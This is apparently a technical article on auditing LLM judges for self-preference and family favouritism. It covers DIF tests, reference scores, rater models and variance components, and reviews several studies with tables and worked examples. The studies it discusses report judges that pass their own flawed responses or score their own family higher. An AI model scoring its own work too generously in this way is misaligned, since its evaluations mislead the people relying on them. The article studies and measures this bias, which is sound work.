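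The next table compares three invented judges, each with 100 responses per group and stratum. Quality is 0 for weak responses and 1 for strong ones.

| Judge | Weak responses passed (own / others) | Strong responses passed (own / others) | β₂ | β₃ | Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same bonus throughout | 30% / 20% | 80% / 70% | 0.54 | 0 | 1.71 |
| Bonus for weak answers only | 40% / 20% | 70% / 70% | 0.98 | −0.98 | 1.61 |
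| Lenient on weak, harsh on strong | 30% / 20% | 60% / 70% | 0.54 | −0.98 | 1.00 |

The Mantel-Haenszel result hardly distinguishes the first two judges, although the second has no bias among strong answers. It misses the third judge's bias because the two effects cancel. Regression also lets the auditor use the reference score without dividing it into strata. But this model assumes that the log odds rise linearly with quality, whereas the Mantel-Haenszel procedure allows each stratum its own pass rate.

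### Why DIF is only a flag

Briggs describes DIF as necessary but not sufficient for concluding that an exam question is biased. The groups may differ in another skill that the question is meant to measure. Similarly, one family of models may nearly always advise patients when to seek emergency care, while another omits this advice but explains the diagnosis better. Their responses may deserve the same overall score, but a fair judge should pass the first family more often on a criterion about emergency advice. To rule out a real difference of this kind, the auditor needs reference verdicts on that criterion.

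Some flags arise by chance. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning*, a study from the testing organisation ACT, simulated exams and found that the Mantel-Haenszel procedure raised false alarms about as often as expected. The study therefore warns that when only about 5% of questions are flagged, many of those flags may be errors. With a rubric of 40 criteria and a 5% significance level, an auditor should expect about two false alarms from a perfectly fair judge.

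For these reasons, testing organisations follow the statistical analysis with a review by subject experts, who try to explain the DIF. Similarly, reviewers of a judge can read the responses that led to a flag and look for a legitimate reason for the difference. Even if they find none, DIF shows only that the judge treats the source differently, not whether it responds to wording and layout or to something else in the text.

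### Few explicit analyses, but several close relatives

Researchers have rarely applied DIF to LLM judges by name. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses a related method, item response theory, which models the probability of each score as a function of an unobserved quality and the properties of the item. The paper studies seven judges, with four versions of each judging prompt as the items, and mentions DIF as a way for future work to include self-preference. Such an extension would need an outside measure of quality, because otherwise, if a judge favoured its own responses under all four prompts, the model would estimate their quality as higher.

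*Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, by Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, uses DIF to look for exam questions that are easier or harder for chatbots than for students with the same overall score. The language models in this study took the tests and did not act as judges.

Other researchers make matched comparisons without calling them DIF. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) measures self-preference against the scores of three other LLMs. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists* (2026) takes questions that the judge answered wrongly and compares how often it votes for its own wrong answer with how often it votes for a wrong answer by a similarly capable model. A judge that could not solve a question may vote almost at random, and without this comparison those votes can look like self-preference.

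### Self-preference in rubric marking

The most detailed evidence at the level of single criteria comes from Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Twelve models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen, GPT and Claude families wrote responses, and each model then judged the responses of all 12. In the main experiments, the judge saw one response and one criterion at a time and decided whether the response met it. The criteria came from three benchmarks:

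- **IFEval** has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as not using commas.
- **LiveCodeBench** consists of programming problems. Pombal and colleagues used 177 of them and turned 5,685 unit tests, which check a program's output for a given input, into criteria.
- **HealthBench** has 5,000 medical conversations and 48,562 criteria, many of them subjective. No program can check these, so the reference was a majority vote of five judges, one from each family.

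For each judge, Pombal and colleagues took the criteria that responses failed according to the reference verdict and calculated how often the judge marked them as met. They then divided this false-pass rate for the judge's own responses by its average rate for responses from models in other families. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. In DIF terms, they matched responses on the reference verdict for each individual criterion and compared sources only among the failures. This removes the problem of the emergency advice, since none of the compared responses met the criterion.

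The last two columns of this table convert some of their false-pass rates into an odds ratio and the ETS index, with the judge's own responses as the reference group.

| Benchmark | Judge | Own failures passed | Unrelated models' failures passed | Published ratio | Odds ratio | ETS index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 | 32 | −8.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 | 2.1 | −1.8 |
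| IFEval | Qwen 3 235B | 80.0% | 61.7% | 1.30 | 2.5 | −2.1 |
| HealthBench | GPT-5 | 8.3% | 5.4% | 1.54 | 1.6 | −1.1 |
| HealthBench | Llama 4 Maverick | 17.0% | 24.1% | 0.71 | 0.65 | +1.0 |

On LiveCodeBench, eight of the 12 judges had ratios significantly above 1. On IFEval, 11 ratios were above 1, but only two significantly so. On HealthBench, six judges had ratios significantly above 1, and four, including both Llama models, had ratios significantly below 1.

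The ratio understates differences when a judge passes nearly everything. On IFEval, Gemma 3 4B wrongly passed 98.6% of its own failures and 95.8% of those by unrelated models. The ratio of these rates is 1.03, and it could not have exceeded 1.04 even if Gemma had passed all of its own failures. The odds ratio is about 3, but this could easily be due to chance because Gemma correctly rejected only two of its own failures.

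GPT-5's ratio of 20 on LiveCodeBench is much harder to attribute to chance, but it probably exaggerates the self-preference. GPT-5 wrote the best code of the 12 models, and strong models' mistakes tend to be harder to spot. A majority vote of five judges, only one of them GPT-5, still had a ratio of 4.2 for GPT-5's code, so other judges also passed many of its failures. To test whether hard-to-spot mistakes explained the ratio, Pombal and colleagues grouped programs by how accurately all 12 judges had marked them. GPT-5's ratio was about 14 in the two hardest of the four groups they highlight, 7 in the next, and 0 in the easiest. When they compared only tests that both GPT-5 and one other model had failed, GPT-5 passed its own failures 5.5 times as often as Claude Sonnet's and 12 times as often as Qwen 3 235B's, so better matching reduces the self-preference but doesn't eliminate it.

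The 337 tests that GPT-5 failed amount to fewer than 337 independent cases. Each problem had 32 tests on average, so the failures may come from relatively few programs. If a judge mistakes an incorrect program for a correct one, it will probably mark most of that program's failed tests as passed. The published confidence intervals treat the verdicts as independent, so they are likely too narrow.

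This result may have little to do with surface features, since a judge may repeat its own misunderstanding of a programming problem. Self-preference was much weaker on IFEval, where criteria such as whether a text contains commas leave less room for misunderstanding. The difference fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because the benchmarks also differ in other ways. Pombal and colleagues separately tested length, predictability and self-recognition as possible causes.

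When Pombal and colleagues compared each judge's responses on HealthBench only with those of models of similar overall quality, some conclusions changed. GPT-5's self-preference ratio fell from 1.54 to 1.38. Qwen 3 235B went from apparent self-preference (1.12) to none (0.95). Claude Haiku 4.5 showed apparent self-preference only after matching, when its ratio rose from 0.90 to 1.13.

Counting false passes also leaves out the responses that a judge wrongly fails. A judge that is less accurate on its own responses may wrongly pass more of them and wrongly fail more of them, without favouring them overall. To measure the net effect on HealthBench, Pombal and colleagues took the difference between each model's total score from a judge and its reference score, then subtracted the judge's average leniency. On a 100-point scale, GPT-5 scored itself 4.6 points too high. Llama 4 Scout scored itself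 2.6 points too high, even though its false-pass ratio was only 0.80.

Gemma 3 4B gave itself the largest bonus, 10.9 points. It is a weak model and a fairly inaccurate judge, so part of this bonus could come from a tendency to score weak models too high and strong ones too low. But it gave only 1.6 and 0.5 extra points to the two Llama models, whose reference scores were even lower, and 8.5 and 5.8 to the stronger Gemma models. This fits family preference better than a general tendency to favour weak models.

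Finally, Pombal and colleagues used a logistic regression to find which types of HealthBench criteria are most open to self-preference. It resembles the DIF regression, but predicts whether the judge is too generous on a criterion. They fitted it to 211,872 verdicts on 400 conversations, adjusting for each judge's general leniency and each conversation's difficulty. The interactions between criterion type and self-judging show which types of criteria make a judge's errors depend most on whether it wrote the response.

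Judging its own response multiplied a judge's odds of an overgenerous verdict by a factor about 2.1 times as large in conversations about emergency referrals and global health as in conversations without a theme label. The estimate for the communication theme was 6.5, but its 95% interval runs from about 1.1 to 38. Self-preference was only slightly stronger, by a factor of 1.08, on criteria that describe a fault and deduct points than on criteria that describe a merit. The average effect of self-judging was close to zero because some judges favoured their own responses and others were harsh on them. An auditor who pooled all 12 judges into a single DIF test could therefore miss strong biases in individual judges.

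## What can stand in for the true quality of a response?

An auditor can't match responses on their true quality, because nobody can observe it. There are four main substitutes. Each requires a different assumption, and if the assumption is wrong, a fair judge can look biased:

| Matching variable | What the auditor has to assume |
|---|---|
| The judge's own total score | The judge treats all sources alike on most criteria |
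| Human ratings | The raters are consistent and don't favour any source themselves |
| Checkable correctness | Correctness is the construct, and responses with the same result are equally good |
| Scores from a panel of unrelated models | The panel's errors don't depend on who wrote the response |

### The judge's own total score

Using the judge's total over all criteria requires no extra measurement, but it hides a bias that is equal on every criterion and gives misleading results when the bias affects only some of them. Suppose a judge scores five criteria from 0 to 10 and adds one point to its own family's responses on two of them. This raises the family's average by 0.4 points per criterion, so when a response from the family has the same total as one from another source, it is actually 0.4 points worse per criterion. The family's response still scores 0.6 points higher on the two favoured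 criteria, but it scores 0.4 points lower on the other three. An auditor who compares responses with equal totals would therefore find a bias on all five criteria, although the judge is biased on only two.

Testing specialists call the practice of dropping suspicious items and matching again purification. For a rubric, it works as follows:

1. Match responses on the total over all criteria and estimate DIF for each criterion.
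2. Leave the criteria with the largest DIF out of the total.
3. Match again on the reduced total and estimate DIF for every criterion, including the ones left out.
4. Repeat until the same criteria stand out twice in a row.

In the example, the auditor would leave out the two favoured criteria and match on the other three. The second round would then correctly show one point of DIF on each favoured criterion and none elsewhere.

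Purification fails if the judge is biased on most criteria. Suppose it adds a point to its own family's responses on four of the five. In the first round, the judge looks only 0.2 points too generous to its family on those four criteria and 0.8 points too harsh on the fair one. The auditor therefore leaves out the fair criterion and matches on the four biased ones. In the second round, the judge appears unbiased on those four and a full point too harsh on the only criterion it scored fairly. Further rounds don't correct this.

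This could easily happen with a judge that rewards the style of its own model family, because the same wording and layout appear throughout the response. An auditor should therefore be reluctant to rely on purification alone.

### Human ratings

*Play Favorites*, the study by Spiliopoulou and colleagues, uses human ratings as the reference. They took 596 prompts for question answering and summarisation and had nine models from 2023 and 2024 respond to each, which gave 5,364 responses. Three trained people rated every response on six criteria, such as helpfulness and faithfulness to a source text. The same nine models then acted as judges. For judge *j* and criterion *c*, the regression is

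    judge's score = a + δ_j + β_j × H + γ_j × own + λ_F × family + η_c + error

H is the average of the three human ratings. The constant *a*, the judge's leniency δ_j and the criterion's effect η_c shift the scores up or down, and β_j is how many points the judge's score rises for each point in the human rating. "Own" is 1 if the judge wrote the response and 0 otherwise, so γ_j is the judge's self-preference. "Family" is 1 for responses by models related to the judge, and λ_F is the family preference. In one of the paper's simulations, β_j is 0.8 and γ_j is 0.25. For a human rating of 0.5, the judge gives another model's response 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 and its own response 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65.

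This is a test for uniform DIF. γ_j is the difference between the judge's scores for its own and unrelated models' responses with the same human rating, and the equation makes this difference the same at every level of quality. It corresponds to β₂ in the logistic regression for DIF, but is in points on the scale instead of log odds. Since the main analysis pools all six criteria, γ_j is an average over them. Spiliopoulou and colleagues also fitted the equation to each criterion separately, which is closer to an ordinary DIF analysis.

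GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all favoured their own responses. Llama 3 8B marked its own responses down, mainly on faithfulness. Claude v2 seemed to favour itself in the raw averages, but had almost no self-preference after adjustment for the human ratings. The GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, while the Llama and Mistral judges did not. The effects were small, but they could change a ranking because most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.0. For example, a difference of 0.02 between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would be about as large as the self-preference.

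Spiliopoulou and colleagues point out that their equation assumes judges and humans share any other preferences, for example for longer responses. If a judge likes long responses more than the humans do and writes long ones itself, the equation counts the difference as self-preference. If the judge writes short ones, its preference for length can hide self-preference. They added a separate length effect for each judge and got almost the same results, but they didn't test other features of style. Because γ_j includes rewards for shared surface features, it may be useful to an auditor looking for them, but it doesn't show which feature is responsible.

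### How an unreliable reference creates apparent bias

Human raters also make errors unrelated to the source. After matching, these errors may not average out, and they can produce a difference between sources even when the judge has no bias.

Let the reference score be R = Q + E, where Q is true quality and E is random error. The reliability *r* is the share of the variance in R that comes from Q, among responses from one source. If a source's true quality averages M, then the best linear prediction of a response's quality is

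    predicted Q = r × R + (1 − r) × M

If *r* is 1, the reference score is exactly right and the source's average doesn't matter. If *r* is lower, a response that scored unusually well for its source probably did so partly by chance, so its true quality is likely to be closer to the source's average than its score is.

Now take two responses with the same R from sources whose average quality differs by *d*. The first term is the same for both, and the predictions differ by

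    (1 − r) × d

For example, suppose *r* is 0.6 and the average quality of responses is 7.5 for model A and 7.0 for model B, so *d* is 0.5. For a response with a reference score of 8, the predicted quality is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 7.5 = 7.8 if A wrote it and 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 7.0 = 7.6 if B did. A fair judge that recognised true quality would therefore score A's response 0.2 points higher on average. If A is that judge, the auditor will wrongly conclude that it adds 0.2 points to its own responses. Regression has the same problem, because random error in H flattens the slope β_j and the quality difference that H fails to capture ends up in γ_j.

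The false bias always has the same sign as *d*, so judges that write better than average appear to overrate their own responses, and judges that write worse appear to underrate theirs. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the stronger models in *Play Favorites*, and Llama 3 8B was one of the weakest, so rater error alone could produce a pattern like the one in the results.

Whether it did depends on the reliability of the human ratings. The average Krippendorff's alpha was 0.28. If we read alpha as the reliability of a single rater, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of *k* raters:

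    r_k = k × r_1 / (1 + (k − 1) × r_1) = 3 × 0.28 / (1 + 2 × 0.28) = 0.54

Matching responses on an average rating with a reliability of 0.54 leaves 46% of a true quality gap in place. The next table repeats this calculation for each criterion. Its last column shows the correlation between the three raters' average and a more expert panel's average on 210 responses.

| Criterion | Alpha | Reliability of the average of three | Share of a true gap left | Correlation with experts |
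|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.47 | 0.73 | 27% | 0.56 |
| Completeness | 0.47 | 0.73 | 27% | 0.47 |
| Logical correctness | 0.31 | 0.57 | 43% | 0.37 |
| Faithfulness | 0.15 | 0.35 | 65% | 0.21 |
| Conciseness | 0.15 | 0.35 | 65% | 0.12 |
| Logical robustness | 0.14 | 0.33 | 67% | 0.23 |

The correlations with the experts average 0.33. If both panels were equally reliable, this would be another, even lower estimate of *r*.

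Spiliopoulou and colleagues reply that alpha is misleading when nearly all responses get high ratings. All three raters gave the same rating 81% of the time, and 91% of ratings fell within the range of the experts' ratings. This problem, which also affects kappa when one verdict is rare, is a good reason not to conclude that the raters were careless. But matching is still difficult, because reliability compares the spread in true quality with the spread in error, and there is little spread in quality if almost all responses are good. However, the quality gap *d* between models is then also small, and so is the false bias in points.

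The self-preference in this study is also small. Suppose a judge's own responses are on average 0.05 better than the other models', and its scores rise by one point for each point of true quality. With a reliability of 0.54, the judge would seem to add 0.05 × (1 − 0.54) = 0.023 to the scores of its own responses even if it didn't favour them. This is about the size of the effect Spiliopoulou and colleagues found.

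Some of Spiliopoulou and colleagues' other results suggest that rater error isn't the whole explanation. Llama 3 8B was harshest on itself for faithfulness, where the humans rated the models almost equally, so *d* was close to zero. When they left out the weakest models, self-preference fell slightly for every judge, as the formula predicts for the stronger ones, but it remained significant for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They also replaced the human ratings with the average scores of judges from another model family and got similar results. Some of the measured self-preference is probably real, but how much is uncertain.

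An auditor can reduce the problem by hiring more raters, but starting from a single-rater reliability of 0.28, it takes about 23 of them to reach 0.90. It's cheaper to estimate the error and subtract it. If *b* is the slope from the regression, the false part of γ_j is roughly

    b × d × (1 − r) / r

Because *r* is uncertain, the auditor should try several plausible values and check whether the self-preference remains at each one. This matters if someone uses the estimate to correct a leaderboard. Spiliopoulou and colleagues recommend subtracting the estimated bias from the judge's scores, but if part of that estimate comes from rater error, the subtraction removes points that the better models earned.

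### Checkable correctness

For some tasks, an auditor can run a program's tests or compare an answer with a key instead of using human ratings. These checks give the same result every time, so if the key is right, their reliability is close to 1 and the false difference nearly disappears.

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) uses tasks of this kind to separate justified self-preference from harmful self-preference, in which a judge prefers its own response even though that response is objectively wrong. Stronger models preferred their own responses more often, but much of this preference was justified because their responses were better. Harmful self-preference remained mainly on questions that the judge had answered badly.

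But correctness is only part of what most evaluators want to measure. A test can show that a program works, but not that the accompanying explanation would help a beginner. An auditor who matches responses on correctness and then compares their helpfulness scores will count real differences in clarity as bias.

Right and wrong are also coarse categories. Responses matched on them can still differ in how serious their mistakes are and how easily a judge can notice them, as with GPT-5's code in Pombal, Rei and Martins' study.

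### A panel of unrelated models

Most open-ended tasks have no answer key, so some researchers ask other LLMs for the reference scores. *Beyond the Surface* combines the verdicts of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 into what it calls gold judgments. The judge under study comes from a different family. It compares its own responses with those of one other model, and its DBG score is

    DBG = share of wins the judge gives itself − share of wins the gold judgments give it

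For example, Qwen2.5-72B gave itself 52.3% of the wins against Llama 3.1 70B, while the gold judgments gave it 54.5%. Its DBG score was therefore −2.2 points, meaning that if anything it underrated its own responses. Without the gold judgments, the difference between Qwen's 52.3% and the 50.0% that the Llama model gave it would have looked like favouritism by at least one of them.

The method assumes that the outside models' own biases towards a response are small or cancel out. As a check, people compared 100 pairs of responses by Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. The larger model's response won 63 comparisons under human judgment and 66 under the gold judgments. But the two agreed on the winner in only 74 of the 100 pairs. Chance agreement at those win rates would be 54%, so kappa is about 0.43. For a DBG score, which is a difference between two averages, disagreements in opposite directions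 cancel. These disagreements matter more if an auditor uses gold judgments to match individual responses. The test also used only one pair of models, so it provides little evidence about whether the gold judgments are equally accurate for other sources.

Yang and colleagues use a panel for matching in the stricter sense. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 2,000 responses by 20 other models from 0 to 10, and two responses to the same question counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Each of the 20 models then judged pairs of equal responses in both orders. Yang and colleagues counted how often a model chose its own response both times, and subtracted how often it chose a designated response both times when other models had written both. The result ranged from −0.229 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to +0.307 for LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan.

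The two panel models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.658. If we treat this as the reliability of one model, the Spearman-Brown formula gives their average a reliability of 0.79. Two sources whose true quality differs by one point would then still differ by about 0.21 points after matching, almost the 0.25 points that Yang and colleagues allow. Human experts grouped 1,000 responses by quality, mostly close calls, and agreed with the panel in 79.8% of pairs on whether the two responses were equal.

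The subtraction removes only part of a judge's general taste for a style, although Yang and colleagues say it removes that taste too. Suppose a judge always prefers responses with headings and otherwise picks whichever response comes first. It always uses headings in its own responses, and other models use them half the time. The judge will choose its own response in both orders only when the competitor has no headings, which is half the time. When other models wrote both responses, it will choose the designated one in both orders only a quarter of the time, when that response has headings and its competitor doesn't. The measured self-preference is 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25, although the judge treats its own headings like anyone else's. The result therefore combines self-preference with a preference for a style the judge shares.

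The models on a panel also have to be unrelated to the models whose responses they rate. Yang and colleagues wanted to exclude the families of their panel models, but the 20 models they tested include two from Google's Gemma line, and the panel includes Google's Gemini. If Gemini overrates Gemma's responses, the panel will match them with responses that are actually better. A fair judge should then choose the Gemma responses less often, so the self-preference measured for the two Gemma models (+0.181 and +0.152) would be too low.

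### Judges that can't tell the answers apart

Even with a perfect reference, a judge that picks winners at random can have a high DBG score without favouring its own responses. It gives itself half of all wins, so if its responses deserve only 8%, its score is 50 − 8 = 42 points. *Beyond the Surface* concludes that larger models are less biased. On AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions, Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 41.7 points and the much larger Qwen2.5-14B only 2.1, but random judging by the smaller model could also produce a gap like this.

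The comparison in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists*, which the paper calls an evaluator-quality baseline, corrects for such votes. Whenever the judge's own response is worse than a competitor's, according to an answer key or a panel, the judge also compares that competitor with another model's losing response to the same question. The estimate of self-preference is the average of

    P(judge votes for its own inferior response) − P(judge votes for another model's inferior response)

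The next table shows the results for Qwen2.5 judges on AlpacaEval, with the responses and gold judgments from *Beyond the Surface*.

| Judge | Votes for its own inferior responses | Excess over other models' inferior responses |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.6% | +4.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.9% | +9.2 points |
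| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.3% | +11.9 points |

Including the baseline reverses the conclusion about model size. The smallest judge votes almost exactly at chance, whoever wrote the inferior response, but looks most biased without the baseline. The larger judges make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes favours their own responses.

Across four earlier experimental designs, nine datasets and 37,448 comparisons, only 51% of the earlier findings remained statistically significant, and measured self-preference fell by 89.6% on average. The abstract of *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists* applies the 89.6% figure to the findings that remained significant, while a summary on the conference website gives it as the share of cases without true self-preference. The paper's introduction and conclusion describe it as the part of self-preference that the baseline accounts for, which fits the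 detailed results best. The average reduction is about 89.6% across 50 of the 54 combinations of judge and dataset, leaving out only those on news summaries.

This average understates the remaining bias for some judges because it includes reductions of more than 100%, where a judge was harsher on its own responses than on other models' responses. Llama 3.3 70B voted for its own wrong answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, 65.4% of the time. After the correction, it still had an excess of 23.3 points.

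The baseline works only if the other models' inferior responses are about as bad as the judge's own. To check this, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists* compares how often the judges and their stand-ins beat the competitor, and finds a correlation of 0.85. Two stricter forms of matching, one requiring the stand-in to give the same wrong answer as the judge, produced similar but less precise results. On open-ended tasks, though, other LLMs still decide which responses are inferior.

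Subtracting the baseline also removes more than the effect of random voting. If the judge favors a style that it shares with the stand-in, that preference benefits both equally, and the subtraction cancels it. A preference for the judge's own model family also cancels if the stand-in belongs to that family. This is appropriate for estimating pure self-preference, but an auditor interested in shared surface features should choose stand-ins from other families and compare their style with the judge's.

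### Testing a reference on known answers

An auditor who wants to use LLM scores as a reference can first test whether the scores distinguish good answers from bad ones. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, did this with 500 questions from each of three benchmarks. For each question, four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters rated a known correct answer and a known incorrect one for truthfulness on a scale from 1 to 5.

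The judges gave right answers an average of 3.91 points and wrong ones 2.32, a difference of only 1.59. When Guerra and colleagues repeated the test with the correct answer in the prompt, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60, a difference of 3.30. The share of right answers rated 4 or 5 rose from 73.3% to 97.5%. Evidently, the judges could use the scale but often failed to identify the right answers without the correct answer in the prompt.

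Guerra and colleagues ran this test because they wanted to combine the judges' ratings in a statistical model that estimates each answer's quality. The model's estimates were stable by the usual technical checks, but those checks can't show whether the ratings reflect quality. Larger judges would probably have done better without the key. Real responses are also harder to classify than these because many are partly right, so a panel that separates clear cases well may still be unreliable for the close ones that an audit depends on.

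## How do rater models separate favour from strictness?

A rater model uses the scores that several judges give to the same responses to estimate response quality and judge severity together. As in the additive equation, an extra term can measure how much a judge favours a source beyond what quality and severity predict.

### The many-facet Rasch model

The many-facet Rasch model, which John Michael Linacre published in 1989, is one of the most widely used rater models. It describes the step from one mark to the next. If P_k is the probability that a judge gives a response the mark *k*, and P_(k−1) the probability of the mark just below, then

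    ln[P_k / P_(k−1)] = θ_n − δ_i − α_j − τ_k

- **θ_n** is the quality of response *n*.
- **δ_i** is the difficulty of criterion *i*, or how hard it is to get high marks on it.
- **α_j** is the severity of judge *j*.
- **τ_k** is the threshold for mark *k*, or how hard this step is compared with the other steps on the scale.

Quality, difficulty, severity and threshold are all measured in logits, the unit of log odds. Suppose a response has a quality of 1.5, the criterion a difficulty of 0.3, the judge a severity of 0.2, and the step from 3 to 4 a threshold of 0. The log odds of a 4 rather than a 3 are then 1.5 − 0.3 − 0.2 − 0 = 1.0, so the judge is e^1.0 = 2.72 times as likely to give a 4 as a 3. If those were the only two options, it would give a 4 in 73% of cases. For a judge with a severity of 0.7, the log odds fall to 0.5, the odds to 1.65 and the chance of a 4 to 62%. Half a logit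 of extra severity divides the odds of the higher score by 1.65 at every step, whatever the response or criterion.

Logits also help avoid false signs of favour at the ends of the scale. Suppose one source's responses are so good that strict and lenient judges both give them 5 out of 5. In raw points, the usual gap between the judges disappears for this source, so the strict judge seems to favour it. The Rasch model predicts smaller gaps in raw points near the top of the scale, so this result doesn't count as an exception.

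A rater model can separate response quality from judge severity only if several judges have scored some of the same responses. If each judge scored only its own family's responses, high marks could come from good responses or lenient judges, and no rater model could separate the two explanations.

Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, point out that the standard model makes the strong assumptions that all raters are equally consistent and that all criteria distinguish good from bad equally well. Rater models also usually assume that a rater is equally severe with everyone, which is false when the rater favours some subjects. Mignemi and colleagues therefore add a term for each combination of rater and subject. For LLM judges, this would allow each judge a separate severity for every response.

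### A separate severity for each source

To look for favouritism, an auditor needs one extra term per judge and source, which covers all of that source's responses:

    ln[P_k / P_(k−1)] = θ_n − δ_i − α_j − τ_k − β_js

β_js is the change in judge *j*'s severity when source *s* wrote the response. If it differs between sources, testing specialists speak of differential rater functioning (DRF). Because of the minus sign, favour is a negative β. For example, a judge with a severity of 0.7 and a β of −0.5 for its own family treats that family as a judge with a severity of 0.2 would. Its odds of giving the higher of two neighbouring marks are 1.65 times what they would be without the favour.

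The meaning of β depends on where the quality values come from. If the model estimates quality from the same judges' scores, an advantage that every judge gives a source becomes part of that source's estimated quality, and β measures only how the judges differ from one another. If the auditor instead fixes quality at values from human ratings (anchoring), β measures how far each judge departs from the human ratings, including departures that all the judges share.

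Anchoring also largely avoids the false bias that comes from matching individual responses on an unreliable reference score, because β depends on a source's average over many responses, where random errors in the reference mostly cancel.

The auditor has to assume that all raters react equally strongly to quality. Suppose source A is one logit better than source B. Most judges reflect the full difference in their scores, but one reflects only half of it. That judge will seem half a logit too generous to B compared with A. If that judge and B belong to the same model family, the result looks just like family preference.

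### Nine language models on a human scale

Sachdeva and Boudol used the many-facet Rasch model to study language models as raters of hate speech. Their data came from a collection of 50,070 social media comments, which 11,143 people had rated on ten questions, such as whether a comment insults a group or calls for violence against it. They used the human ratings to fix the hatefulness of each comment and the difficulty of each question. They then had nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B, answer the same questions, and estimated each model's severity on the human scale. A more severe rater here has a higher threshold for calling a comment hateful. All nine models were less severe than the median human.

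To find out whether severity depended on the question, they added a term for each of the 90 combinations of model and question. They fitted this version to 70 comments with more than 200 human annotations each, and 30 of the 90 terms were significant. All nine models were more likely to answer yes to the general question of whether a comment contains hate speech than their overall severity predicted, and were generally less likely to say that it dehumanises a group or calls for violence or genocide.

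The test closest to an audit for favouritism used 5,990 comments and 14 target groups. Of the 126 combinations of model and target group, 82 had a significant DRF term. Chance alone would produce about 13 at *p* < 0.1, the loosest significance level that Sachdeva and Boudol mark. All nine models had a lower threshold for hatefulness when a comment was about Muslims, and most had a higher one when it was about gay people. Anchoring made these shared tendencies visible, because without it the rater model would have treated the comments about Muslims as more hateful.

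Severity also depended on the prompt. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the questions, four models became significantly stricter, and GPT-OSS 120B's odds of moving up a step on the rating scale fell by nearly half. Asking one question at a time left the raters' severity ranking much the same (a rank correlation of .85), but Llama 3.3 70B's severity rose from −1.27 to −0.11 logits. Estimates of a judge's severity therefore apply only to the prompt used to obtain them.

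The study shows that DRF analysis can detect when a language-model rater's severity depends on the group a comment targets. It doesn't show whether judges favour related models, because people wrote all of these comments. To test for favouritism, an auditor would run the analysis with the model that wrote each response in place of the target group.

### Splitting the variation into components

Generalizability theory uses the same kind of data but estimates how much each influence contributes to the variation in scores. It divides the single error term of classical test theory into variance components for sources such as raters, tasks and occasions, as *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) explains.

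The two invented cases from the beginning, in which models A and B score each other, show how this works. In both cases, the four average scores have a mean of 7.0, and their squared deviations from it add up to 2. In case 1, where the judges agreed that A was better, half of this total comes from the difference between sources and half from the difference in severity. In case 2, where each judge preferred its own responses, half comes from the difference in severity and half from the judge-by-source interaction. A full analysis also corrects each component for what random error would add to it.

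Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, applied this to about 350,000 judgments. Nine judges scored the answers of 42 systems (14 models with three prompt configurations each) three times on a scale from 0 to 5. The questions came from MT-Bench, Arena-Hard, AlpacaEval 2 and a set that Anand selected to distinguish well between systems. That last set used a slightly different list of systems. Repeated scores let an analyst separate random variation from a real interaction, but only if the judge actually runs again. At first, the provider's server returned stored copies for 99.8% of the repeats, which made the judges look perfectly consistent.

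The judge-by-source component limits what a single judge can achieve. More questions average out the other errors, but every question goes to the same judge with the same leanings. The reliability of the comparison between systems therefore approaches

    Var(source) / [Var(source) + Var(judge × source)]

On MT-Bench, this limit was 0.600 with all nine judges. It rose to 0.798 when Anand left out a deliberately weak judge, an outdated one and a duplicate. Rearranging the formula gives a judge-by-source variance that was 67% of the variance between sources in the full panel and 25% in the smaller one. Across all four sets of questions, the smaller panel's percentage ranged from 8% to 25%.

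A variance component doesn't show which texts a judge favours, though. A judge that gives more weight than others to concision increases it as much as a judge that favours models from its own family. In a separate test with five open-weight judges, Anand found that judges from different families disagreed 2.17 times as much as judges from the same family, after adjusting for how each used the scale. This is consistent with a family effect but doesn't show that judges favour their own family. To show that, an auditor has to compare the scores judges give to related and unrelated sources.

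Analysts often use variance components to plan an evaluation, which is called a D-study. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) notes that with LLMs, items, prompt variants and repeats all share one computing budget. It recommends a small pilot study in which a broad set of judges score the same material. Anand calculates that an evaluation with 30 MT-Bench questions needs five current judges to reach a reliability of 0.8.

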